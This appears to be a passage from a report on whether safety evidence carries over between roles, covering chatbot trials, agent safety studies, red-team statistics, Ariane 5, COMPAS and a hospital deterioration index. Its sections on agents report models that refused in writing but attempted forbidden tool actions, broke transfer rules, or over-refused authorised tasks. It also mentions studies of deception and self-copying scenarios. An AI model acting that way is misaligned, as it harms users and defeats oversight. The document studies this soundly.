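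The models had enough medical knowledge to help, but participants often left out important details and didn't always pick the right condition from the models' suggestions. Losses at each step multiply. If users give enough information 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users accept it 55% of the time, they end up with the right answer in only 37% of cases. A model that always named the right condition at its step would add only about two percentage points. Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. A hospital that wants an adviser for patients therefore can't rely on exam scores, and the study doesn't show how well the same models would advise doctors, who know which details matter.

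Staff behind the scenes can matter as much as the user. The trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health, is often the best evidence available for such systems because its participants had real symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved considerably more with the chatbot. For depression, the difference was about 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations, several times Tessa's effect on concern about weight and shape.

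Trained clinicians and researchers monitored the chatbot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant mentioning suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions for 106 people with access to the chatbot. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need more than 26,000 interventions over a similar period, about 12,000 of them to correct bad replies. These projections are rough because the counts are small, but a company that relied on the trial's safety record and dropped the monitoring would leave work on about this scale undone.

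The average benefit might persist without the staff, since most participants probably never needed them, though knowing that professionals were watching may have made people more willing to use the chatbot. The safety result is much less likely to hold. The trial compared a supervised service with a waiting list and did not estimate the harm that an unsupervised service would do.

### From answers to actions

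When a chat model answers a question, a person usually decides what to do next. An agent can act directly, using *tools*, software functions for tasks such as searching records or making payments. Developers give the model a list of tools, and surrounding software called a *scaffold* turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. Even if the model is the same, the task and the human oversight have both changed.

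Many tests of language models measure how often the models refuse harmful requests in chat. In 2026 several groups checked whether this evidence carries over to agents. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

Pan and colleagues then looked for the cause inside three small models. Earlier research had found a pattern of internal activity that tends to be stronger when a chat model is about to refuse. They measured how well this pattern separated harmful requests from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama, the pattern scored 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with the full agent setup. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the chat barely lowered the score, so length didn't explain the drop. Most of it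 came from the structured format in which developers normally list an agent's tools. When they described the same tools in plain text, the score rose to 0.89. They suggest that training may have taught models to associate the structured format with taking action. A safety check based on this finding judges each request against the plain-text tool descriptions before the agent can act. It raised the average refusal rate across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%.

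In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a larger and more detailed comparison of how far a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested five openly available models. Each harmful request had a chat version and versions for a model with tools. Fixed rules checked whether the model tried to do something forbidden, such as retrieve protected data or skip a required authorisation, but no real action followed.

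The table gives the results for ordinary prompts with tools. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe action, if refused in chat | Unsafe action, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
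| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Llama was about half as likely to attempt an unsafe action on a request it had refused in chat, but for Qwen a refusal made little difference. The chat results would not have revealed this difference, because the two models refused almost the same share of requests. Command-R used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those uses was unsafe, so its low figures are not evidence of good judgement.

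Gupta and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in their experiment. The prompts for models with tools mentioned particular tools, so the wording changed along with the ability to act. Pan and colleagues kept the request identical and still found a large drop, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, adding safety reminders to otherwise neutral instructions also reduced the rate of unsafe actions on requests refused in chat, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Evidence about an agent therefore applies to the model under the instructions used in the test, not to the model alone.

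Models can also break rules on ordinary requests, not just harmful ones like these. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, set up a simulated bank with a firm limit on each transfer and gave two models routine requests, with the same prompts and rules in chat and with tools. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B never did so on plain requests but did on 76% of ambiguous ones. In chat, Llama never recommended breaking the rules. The abstract reports perfect compliance in chat for both models, but the results show that Mistral's answers broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. A chat model can't make a transfer, so the study compares bad advice with bad actions, which is also the comparison a bank would need before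 it turned an adviser into an agent.

### Stronger models, and the opposite mistake

Most of these models are small, but more capable models can also behave inconsistently. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. All six at least occasionally refused in their written reply but attempted the forbidden action in the same session, even with explicit safety instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden action in 79% of the sessions where it refused in writing, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7%. Most of the prompts were deliberate attempts at manipulation, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users, but they are evidence against scoring an agent's safety by reading its replies.

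Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocks forbidden actions. It reduced leaks of personal information for every model, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. But the models attempted forbidden actions about as often with the blocks as without them, though the experiment could only detect differences of at least 10 to 13 points. In one session, Claude identified the request as manipulative in its written reasoning but went ahead, on the grounds that the tools' own access controls would decide what was allowed, and the blocks stopped it. An organisation that counted only completed harms would have recorded a success and could have concluded that the model was safe to use without the blocks. As with Therabot and its staff, the safety record reflects both the model and its supervision.

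Making a model refuse more is only a partial answer, because it may also refuse legitimate work. *AgentBoundary* (2026) varies whether a task looks risky separately from whether the agent has permission to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Hospitals and banks have plenty of legitimate work that looks risky. An overcautious chat model wastes a user's time, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave records half changed. Evidence of safety can therefore fail to transfer because the agent takes actions it shouldn't, and evidence of usefulness can fail to transfer because it refuses tasks it should complete.

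Agents also take many steps, so small error rates add up. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its answers. A person who reads each answer before acting and catches nine in ten of these mistakes still acts on a harmful one in 0.1% of answers. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 5% with that person checking and 39% without, if the errors are independent. The true figure could be higher, because models tend to make more mistakes once their earlier output contains errors.

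A test that records only whether an agent completed its task can miss such mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small typo gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of the project. They also cite customer-service agents that refunded or charged people more than double the correct amount. They recommend examining the record of each step as well as the result. Someone reusing evidence can also use those records to see where a human would previously have had a chance to intervene.

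### Why questionnaire answers are weak evidence about agents

Some safety tests only describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which option is ethical. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that using the answers to predict how an agent will behave assumes that they carry over from a bare model to the same model inside a scaffold, and that behaviour carries over from the test situations to real use. They concentrate on the first assumption and identify four differences between a bare model and one inside a scaffold.

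An agent's input is longer and messier than a questionnaire's. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow, mention that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A working agent would find the news of its replacement in an email among unrelated messages and documents, and nobody would ask the question. The output also differs, because an agent assembles its own sequence of actions instead of choosing from a list. It also reacts to the results of earlier actions, so steps that look harmless individually can add up to harm. The scaffold may prompt the model to plan and give it a memory, which changes how it reaches a decision.

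None of these differences proves that the answers are wrong. Psychologists use questionnaires with people despite similar gaps, but they first check that the answers match behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that developers of AI questionnaires have generally skipped this step. They also cite evidence that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. If two descriptions of the same situation produce different predictions, at least one of the predictions must be false. They accept that the evidence is preliminary and that this is still an open empirical question. Gupta and colleagues' results support a moderate version of their argument. What models did in chat was related to what they did with tools, but the strength of the relationship varied too much between models to be assumed.

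Testing a model's behaviour directly is better than asking it about itself, but the results may not hold in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies such as strategic deception. It recommends behavioural tests of deception over self-reports, yet rated none of the 19 studies as high in external validity. Most dangerous behaviours can't be tested in fully realistic conditions without risking the harm they could cause. A simulated bank is closer to an agent's job than a questionnaire is, but it is still a source role with its own system version, instructions and tools.

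### Whether safety training carries over

Developers could try to solve the problem by training a model to behave well in any role. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that current methods achieve this, because much of the training relies on comparing short written answers and so has the same four gaps as a questionnaire. Training the model in a scaffold would help, but other companies may later put it into different ones.

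In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older version of Anthropic's Claude to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell almost to zero, although advising someone else is a very different task. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. By contrast, training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

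The failure of the narrow training shows that a good safety score can mislead. If a developer trains an agent on examples close to a test, the score may reflect little more than familiarity with the test, and it then has almost no value as evidence for a new role. The success with ethical advice shows that training on one kind of text can carry over to a very different kind of test, but it doesn't establish that the same training would work for an agent handling payments or patient records.

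Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer who wants to count a chat model's safety training as evidence for an agent therefore needs to test the agent with the tools, instructions and supervision it will have in its new role, on cases unlike those in its training.

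## What a clean safety record in one role says about another

Organisations often justify moving a system to a new role by pointing out that it has run for months without a serious failure. Statisticians can calculate how much such a record shows about the original role and, with one strong assumption, about a different one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a chatbot has held 3,000 conversations without a serious failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up yet. If each conversation fails with probability $f$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ go well is $(1-f)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

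$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which is}\quad f \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 clean conversations, it gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but the record can't show that. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Nuclear engineers rely on the same calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) mentions tests of the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station, where engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000.

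The rule works only if someone notices and reports every failure. If people report one failure in ten, 3,000 conversations without a complaint give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, not 0.1%. NEDA's statement that 5,200 people had used Tessa without complaints would therefore have been weak evidence of safety even if it had been accurate.

The conversations also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 came from 120 people who had 25 each, with a correlation of 0.1 between one person's conversations. By the standard correction that Kaur describes, they carry about as much information as 880 independent conversations, which raises the bound to 0.34%. Kaur warns that using the corrected number in the formula gives only a rough guide. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assessors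 can drop the assumption of independence if they include their doubts about it in the calculation.

Even a perfect record applies to only one *usage profile*, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in a role. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given usage profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites the 2025 paper's results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would get about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

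### Carrying the bound to a new usage profile

Let $a_i$ be the share of situation $i$ in the source role, $b_i$ its share in the target role, and $f_i$ the system's failure rate in that situation. The strong assumption is that $f_i$ is the same in both roles. The failure rate in the target role is then

$$\sum_i b_i f_i = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{a_i}\, a_i f_i \;\le\; \max_i\!\left(\frac{b_i}{a_i}\right) \times \sum_i a_i f_i$$

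The last sum is the failure rate in the source role. So the target rate is at most the source rate times the largest ratio $b_i/a_i$, which is the ratio for the situation whose frequency grows by the largest factor.

Suppose the chatbot moves to a helpline where 60% of conversations involve a crisis. The table shows what 3,000 clean conversations prove about the helpline, depending on how many of them involved a crisis.

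| Crisis share in source role | Crisis conversations in the record | Largest ratio | Upper bound on the helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,800 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 300 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 30 | 60 | 6% |
| None | 0 | Infinite | None |

A chatbot that had no crisis conversations in its source role could fail in every crisis and still have the same safety record from that role. This lack of overlap also prevents researchers from applying a trial's result to a group the trial left out.

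The 30 crisis conversations are enough to check the 6% figure. The rule of three gives a bound of 3/30, or 10%, on the failure rate in a crisis. Since 60% of helpline conversations involve a crisis, the bound for the helpline is 0.6 × 10% = 6%. Solving the original equation exactly gives 5.7%. The other 2,970 conversations barely affect the result, so a report of "3,000 conversations without a failure" gives a helpline's managers little more evidence than the 30 crisis conversations alone.

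The bound rises much less when the chatbot moves in the opposite direction. If the 3,000 clean conversations came from the helpline and the chatbot then moved to a role with 1% crises, ordinary conversations would have the largest ratio, since their share would rise from 40% to 99%. The bound would be about 0.25%. A record from a role with many difficult cases is therefore more reusable than an equally long record from an easy role.

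### The worst case and extra tests

The ratio bound assumes that the record reflects how often each situation occurred in the source role. Bishop and Povyakalo use the number of tests of each kind instead, so the tests don't have to mirror any real role. If $n_i$ is the number of failure-free tests of situation $i$, their 95% bound is

$$\max_i\!\left(\frac{b_i}{n_i}\right) \times \ln 20$$

If the expected number of failures among the tests, $\sum_i n_i f_i$, were more than about three, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The record doesn't show which situations those three expected failures would come from. In the worst case, they all come from the situation with the most uses in the target role per test, which for the chatbot is a crisis. Bishop and Povyakalo prove that the formula never gives too low a bound, though the bound can be too high when there are few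 tests of the critical kind.

Their example has 3,000 tests of five kinds of event, with only six tests of the rarest. The bound is 0.1% if events in operation occur in the same proportions as in the tests. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of events instead of 0.2%, the true bound is 4.0% and the formula gives 5.1%. An older formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.2%, about a twentieth of the true bound, so an engineer who used it would be far too confident.

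Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind, 10% more testing overall, would reduce the bound to 0.22%. The same approach works for the chatbot. Proving a 0.1% bound on the helpline requires 1,800 clean crisis conversations, 1,770 more than the chatbot has. Collecting that many in its old role would require about 180,000 conversations in total.

All of this depends on how finely the analyst divides situations into categories. Suppose people described 27 of the 30 crises openly and only hinted at the other three, but half of all crises on the helpline are hinted at. Hints then make up 30% of helpline conversations, and the formula's bound rises from 6% to 30%, or to 19% if calculated exactly. The 6% figure was correct only if the chatbot handles hints and open statements equally well. Even a narrow category can hide large differences. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a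 prompt's format, but not its meaning, altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The definition of failure has to stay the same too. If a chat model becomes an agent, the failure rate for the same request can change, which breaks the assumption that $f_i$ is constant.

### Ariane 5 and the untested trajectory

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

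The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One part aligned the sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this part run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

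The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold numbers no larger than 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal speed early in its flight to exceed this limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The conversion failed, and the computer running the software shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

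The engineers had found seven variables that could cause an overflow but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal bias unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification.

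Two kinds of test could have revealed the fault. The supplier could have fed the inertial reference system simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the specification omitted the trajectory. The project team could also have included the real system in its many simulations of complete flights, but it used a software stand-in. The team had planned to use the real system but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered the system already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

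High horizontal speed early in the flight never occurred on Ariane 4 but occurred on every Ariane 5 flight, so under the ratio bound, no number of successful Ariane 4 launches could have limited the failure rate on Ariane 5. Even if the trajectories had been identical, the Ariane 4 record would have been only modest evidence. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) counts 116 Ariane 4 missions up to 2003, many of them after the accident, and assumes that the component worked in all of them. By the rule of three, that record would only show a failure rate below about 2.6% per flight.

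Unlike Tessa's operators, the Ariane engineers kept the relevant software essentially unchanged. Its new role was enough to make it fail.

### Proven in use

Engineering standards allow people to reuse a safety record, but on strict conditions. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, lets a manufacturer argue that a component is *proven in use*. According to a summary by Omron, a maker of automation equipment, the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ, the manufacturer needs further analysis and testing.

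The standard grades safety functions by four integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) calculates that a continuously running function would need to operate without failure for 300,000 hours to meet the level 1 target with 95% confidence, and for 300 million hours to meet the level 4 target. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) restricts proven-in-use claims for software to levels 1 and 2, and requires a description of the previous use. IEC's draft of the next edition extends the requirements to levels 3 and 4.

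Ladkin argues that past and future inputs must have identical distributions, and gives an example of why similar ones aren't enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops performing its normal function. The operating records contain no such combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the records.

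The way a system is used can also change while its application stays the same. Schäbe and Braband discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One fault appeared only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. A clean record with inexperienced operators was therefore weak evidence that the machine was safe with experienced ones.

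### Why model updates strain the argument

Schäbe and Braband write that fixing a bug usually makes a component a different one in a proven-in-use argument. For a language model service, Zhao counts the model's weights, the system prompt, the search tools, the filters and the routing between models as part of the version. A change to any of them can invalidate earlier evidence. Zhao also cites a comparison of ChatGPT versions a few months apart that found substantial differences in behaviour.

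Suppose a helpline chatbot handles 20 crisis conversations a day. It needs 150 days without a failure to establish an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate in them. If its supplier replaces the model every 90 days, no version will have more than 1,800 such conversations, so even a perfect record can't bring the bound below 0.17%. Combining the records of successive versions would give a smaller bound, but that bound wouldn't describe any version the helpline had used.

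Self-driving cars raise the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) states that its results apply only between significant software updates or changes of environment, unless the analyst extends the model to allow for them.

Discarding the whole record after every update would be too strict, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a way to give it partial credit. The assessor states how confident they are that a new version, or a new city, is no more dangerous than the old one, then calculates how many more miles the car must drive without a fatality. How much the old record counts depends on that confidence, so the assessor needs evidence to support it. For a chatbot, that evidence could come from running the old and new versions on the same set of crisis conversations.

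These calculations also usually require software to return to a known state after each use. A reactor protection system resets after each emergency, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations does not. Its hundredth conversation with someone may carry risks that the first didn't, so a record of mostly first conversations can't rule them out.

### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, also has a proven-in-use route, but it offers another that relies less on past use. A supplier can develop a *safety element out of context*, a component meant for vehicles whose design the supplier doesn't yet know. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe the process in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle and its safety requirements, then develops and tests the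 component against them. The manufacturer has to establish that the assumptions hold before relying on the supplier's evidence. According to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, a safety manual describes the constraints on using the component and the work the manufacturer has to do.

Šljivo and colleagues propose writing these conditions as contracts, each pairing assumptions with a guarantee. A chatbot's contract might guarantee that a person in danger reaches a human, assuming that users write in English and a trained volunteer is always on duty. If the new service has nobody on duty overnight, the guarantee no longer applies, however good the old record is. A contract also remains more useful than a record of use after a software update, although the supplier still has to show that the new version meets the guarantee.

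After the Ariane accident, Lions similarly recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in flight software and state every restriction on the use of equipment. A stated limit on horizontal speed would have visibly conflicted with Ariane 5's trajectory. This approach is limited because people can't list assumptions they don't know they are making. Ladkin describes software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

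### What clean red-team results can support

A new AI system's record often comes from *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, rather than from ordinary use. Kaur applies the rule of three to these tests and finds that the usual numbers of tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

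| True rate of harmful output | Chance that a model passes all 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on it gives a bound of 0.14%. These figures are calculated as if the prompts were independent, though developers often write many from the same template.

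Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team's method would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If one full campaign fails to produce harm, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses, when the unsafe model produces the harm in 1 in 1,000 responses and the safe model in 1 in 2,000. Each campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the testers adapt each prompt to the previous answers. Nobody can tell how strongly a failed campaign supports safety without knowing how often the method succeeds against each kind of model.

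Adding test prompts doesn't correct for a different usage profile. Kaur points out that a clean result sets no limit on harm in deployment unless we assume some link between the test prompts and real ones. A model could fail on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of its real use, which would make the ratio $b_i/a_i$ enormous. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks, as they are meant to.

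Difficult tests can even be an advantage, as with the record from the helpline. Zhao notes that testers can include more of the cases likely to cause failure, then reweight the results to match a particular profile. Reweighting requires knowing how many tests of each kind they ran and what they counted as one test. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The developers had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful response.

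## Documented cases of role creep: sentencing, COVID-19 wards and crisis conversations

The Ariane engineers knew that they were putting old software into a new rocket. Role creep can be harder to notice, because people may start using a system for a second purpose while still using it for the first. Judges did this with a tool for managing offenders, hospitals with a warning score for general patients, and members of the public with chatbots made for everyday questions.

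### COMPAS: from managing offenders to sentencing them

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Staff enter details from the person's criminal file and an interview, and the program gives scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A separate part identifies needs, such as housing or help with drug use.

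The best-known ruling on the use of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). According to the court, only probation and parole departments used such tools at first, and the practice spread to sentencing as officials across the country looked for ways to reduce reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012.

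The state charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Corrections staff prepared a sentencing report that included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still presented the scores as "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

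Corrections staff use COMPAS to decide how closely to supervise someone and which programmes to offer, whereas a judge decides whether to lock someone up and for how long. The court listed the purposes of sentencing as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation. A forecast of reoffending is relevant to some of these, but it can't establish how much punishment a person deserves. The court called risk scores "a poor fit" for setting the length and severity of a sentence.

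Errors also do more harm when a tool moves from corrections to sentencing. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 offenders would reoffend, and that a moderately accurate tool gives high scores to 60% of them and to 30% of the other 600. It then gives high scores to 240 people who would reoffend and 180 who wouldn't. A corrections department might supervise those 180 people more closely than necessary. At sentencing, some of them could go to prison instead of getting probation, even though the tool's error rate is the same.

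The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned mainly that judges need fuller information, and that many criminal justice decisions had rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. Loomis had objected that he couldn't challenge a secret formula. The court replied that he could check the answers to the 21 questions listed in his report and dispute the resulting scores. It also relied on the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

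The opinion is right to compare the scores with intuition, but it cites no study of whether judges sentence better with the scores than without them. The studies it cites measure how well the scores predict reoffending, with mixed results. New York found COMPAS satisfactory. Researchers who assessed it for California in 2007 could not recommend it for use with individuals. A 2010 California study found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study.

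The court responded with limits and warnings. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. They may use the scores to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set its conditions. Any report to a judge that includes COMPAS scores must carry these warnings:

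- Northpointe keeps the formula secret.
- The scores identify groups at high risk, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

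The last two warnings concern different gaps in the evidence. A Wisconsin study could show whether the scores predict reoffending among the state's offenders, and the court said it would then remove or revise that warning. But even if the scores do predict reoffending, that would not show that they help judges choose sentences, which is a different task.

The limits are also hard to apply. When a judge is choosing between probation and prison, deciding whether supervision would be safe comes close to deciding whether to imprison the person. The court allowed the score to be one factor but not the deciding one. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that the ruling was one of the most sophisticated on such tools so far, but that, all else being equal, a high score would still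 make a person much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

The Harvard Law Review comment *State v. Loomis* argues that the warnings are unlikely to work because they don't convey how serious the criticisms are, and judges who can't see the formula can't work out how far to discount a score. People also tend to give expert-looking numbers more weight than other evidence, and to stay close to the first figure they see. The comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies exist. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in the case, would have required judges to explain on the record how strong and relevant the tool is. She also complained that the court had refused a brief from Northpointe despite struggling to understand COMPAS.

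The critics' objection to the warning about minority offenders is persuasive. ProPublica's analysis found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, though Northpointe disputes this. A judge who reads only that studies have "raised questions" cannot tell whether to adjust a score slightly or ignore it. Still, the critics infer their prediction about judges from general psychology. Researchers could test it by giving judges the same case with and without the score, and with and without the warnings.

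### The Epic Deterioration Index on COVID-19 wards

The Epic Deterioration Index alerts hospital staff to the risk that a patient will soon die or need resuscitation, a rapid-response team or intensive care. Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, built it with data from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. Every 15 minutes, the index combines a patient's age, vital signs, nursing assessments and laboratory results into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater risk.

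In 2020, hospitals began using the index for patients with COVID-19, a disease that did not exist when Epic collected its data. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* that nobody had published a peer-reviewed study of its accuracy in any group of patients. Epic had not published detailed performance figures either. Hospitals were already using the index in conflicting ways and with very different thresholds, while an Epic spokesperson said some were using it "with confidence".

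Singh and colleagues tested the index on 392 hospital stays by adults with COVID-19 admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital between 9 March and 20 May 2020, excluding patients who went straight to intensive care. In 103 of the stays (26%), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The hospital had been calculating the index since 2018 without showing it to clinicians. This made the test cleaner, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if staff act on it and prevent the emergency.

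The researchers measured *discrimination*, which is how well the index separates patients who deteriorate from those who don't. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who didn't. They examined two possible uses of the index. One was to find patients who need more care, which is what Epic built it for. The other was to find patients who could safely go home or move to a less intensive setting, such as a field hospital, to free up beds.

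| | Finding patients who need more care | Finding patients who could have less |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | All 392 hospital stays | 286 patients still in hospital after 48 hours without deteriorating |
| Share who later deteriorated | 26% | 19% |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Signal | Score reaches 68.8 | Score stays at or below 37.9 for the first 48 hours |
| How often the signal is right | 74% | 90% |
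| Share of deteriorating patients whom the signal misclassifies | 61% | 9% |

A high score was a good reason to pay attention to a patient, since about three in four patients who reached the threshold deteriorated. But staff who waited for a high score would have missed about 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated. The median warning came 24 hours before the patient deteriorated, though a quarter of warnings came no more than 1.4 hours before.

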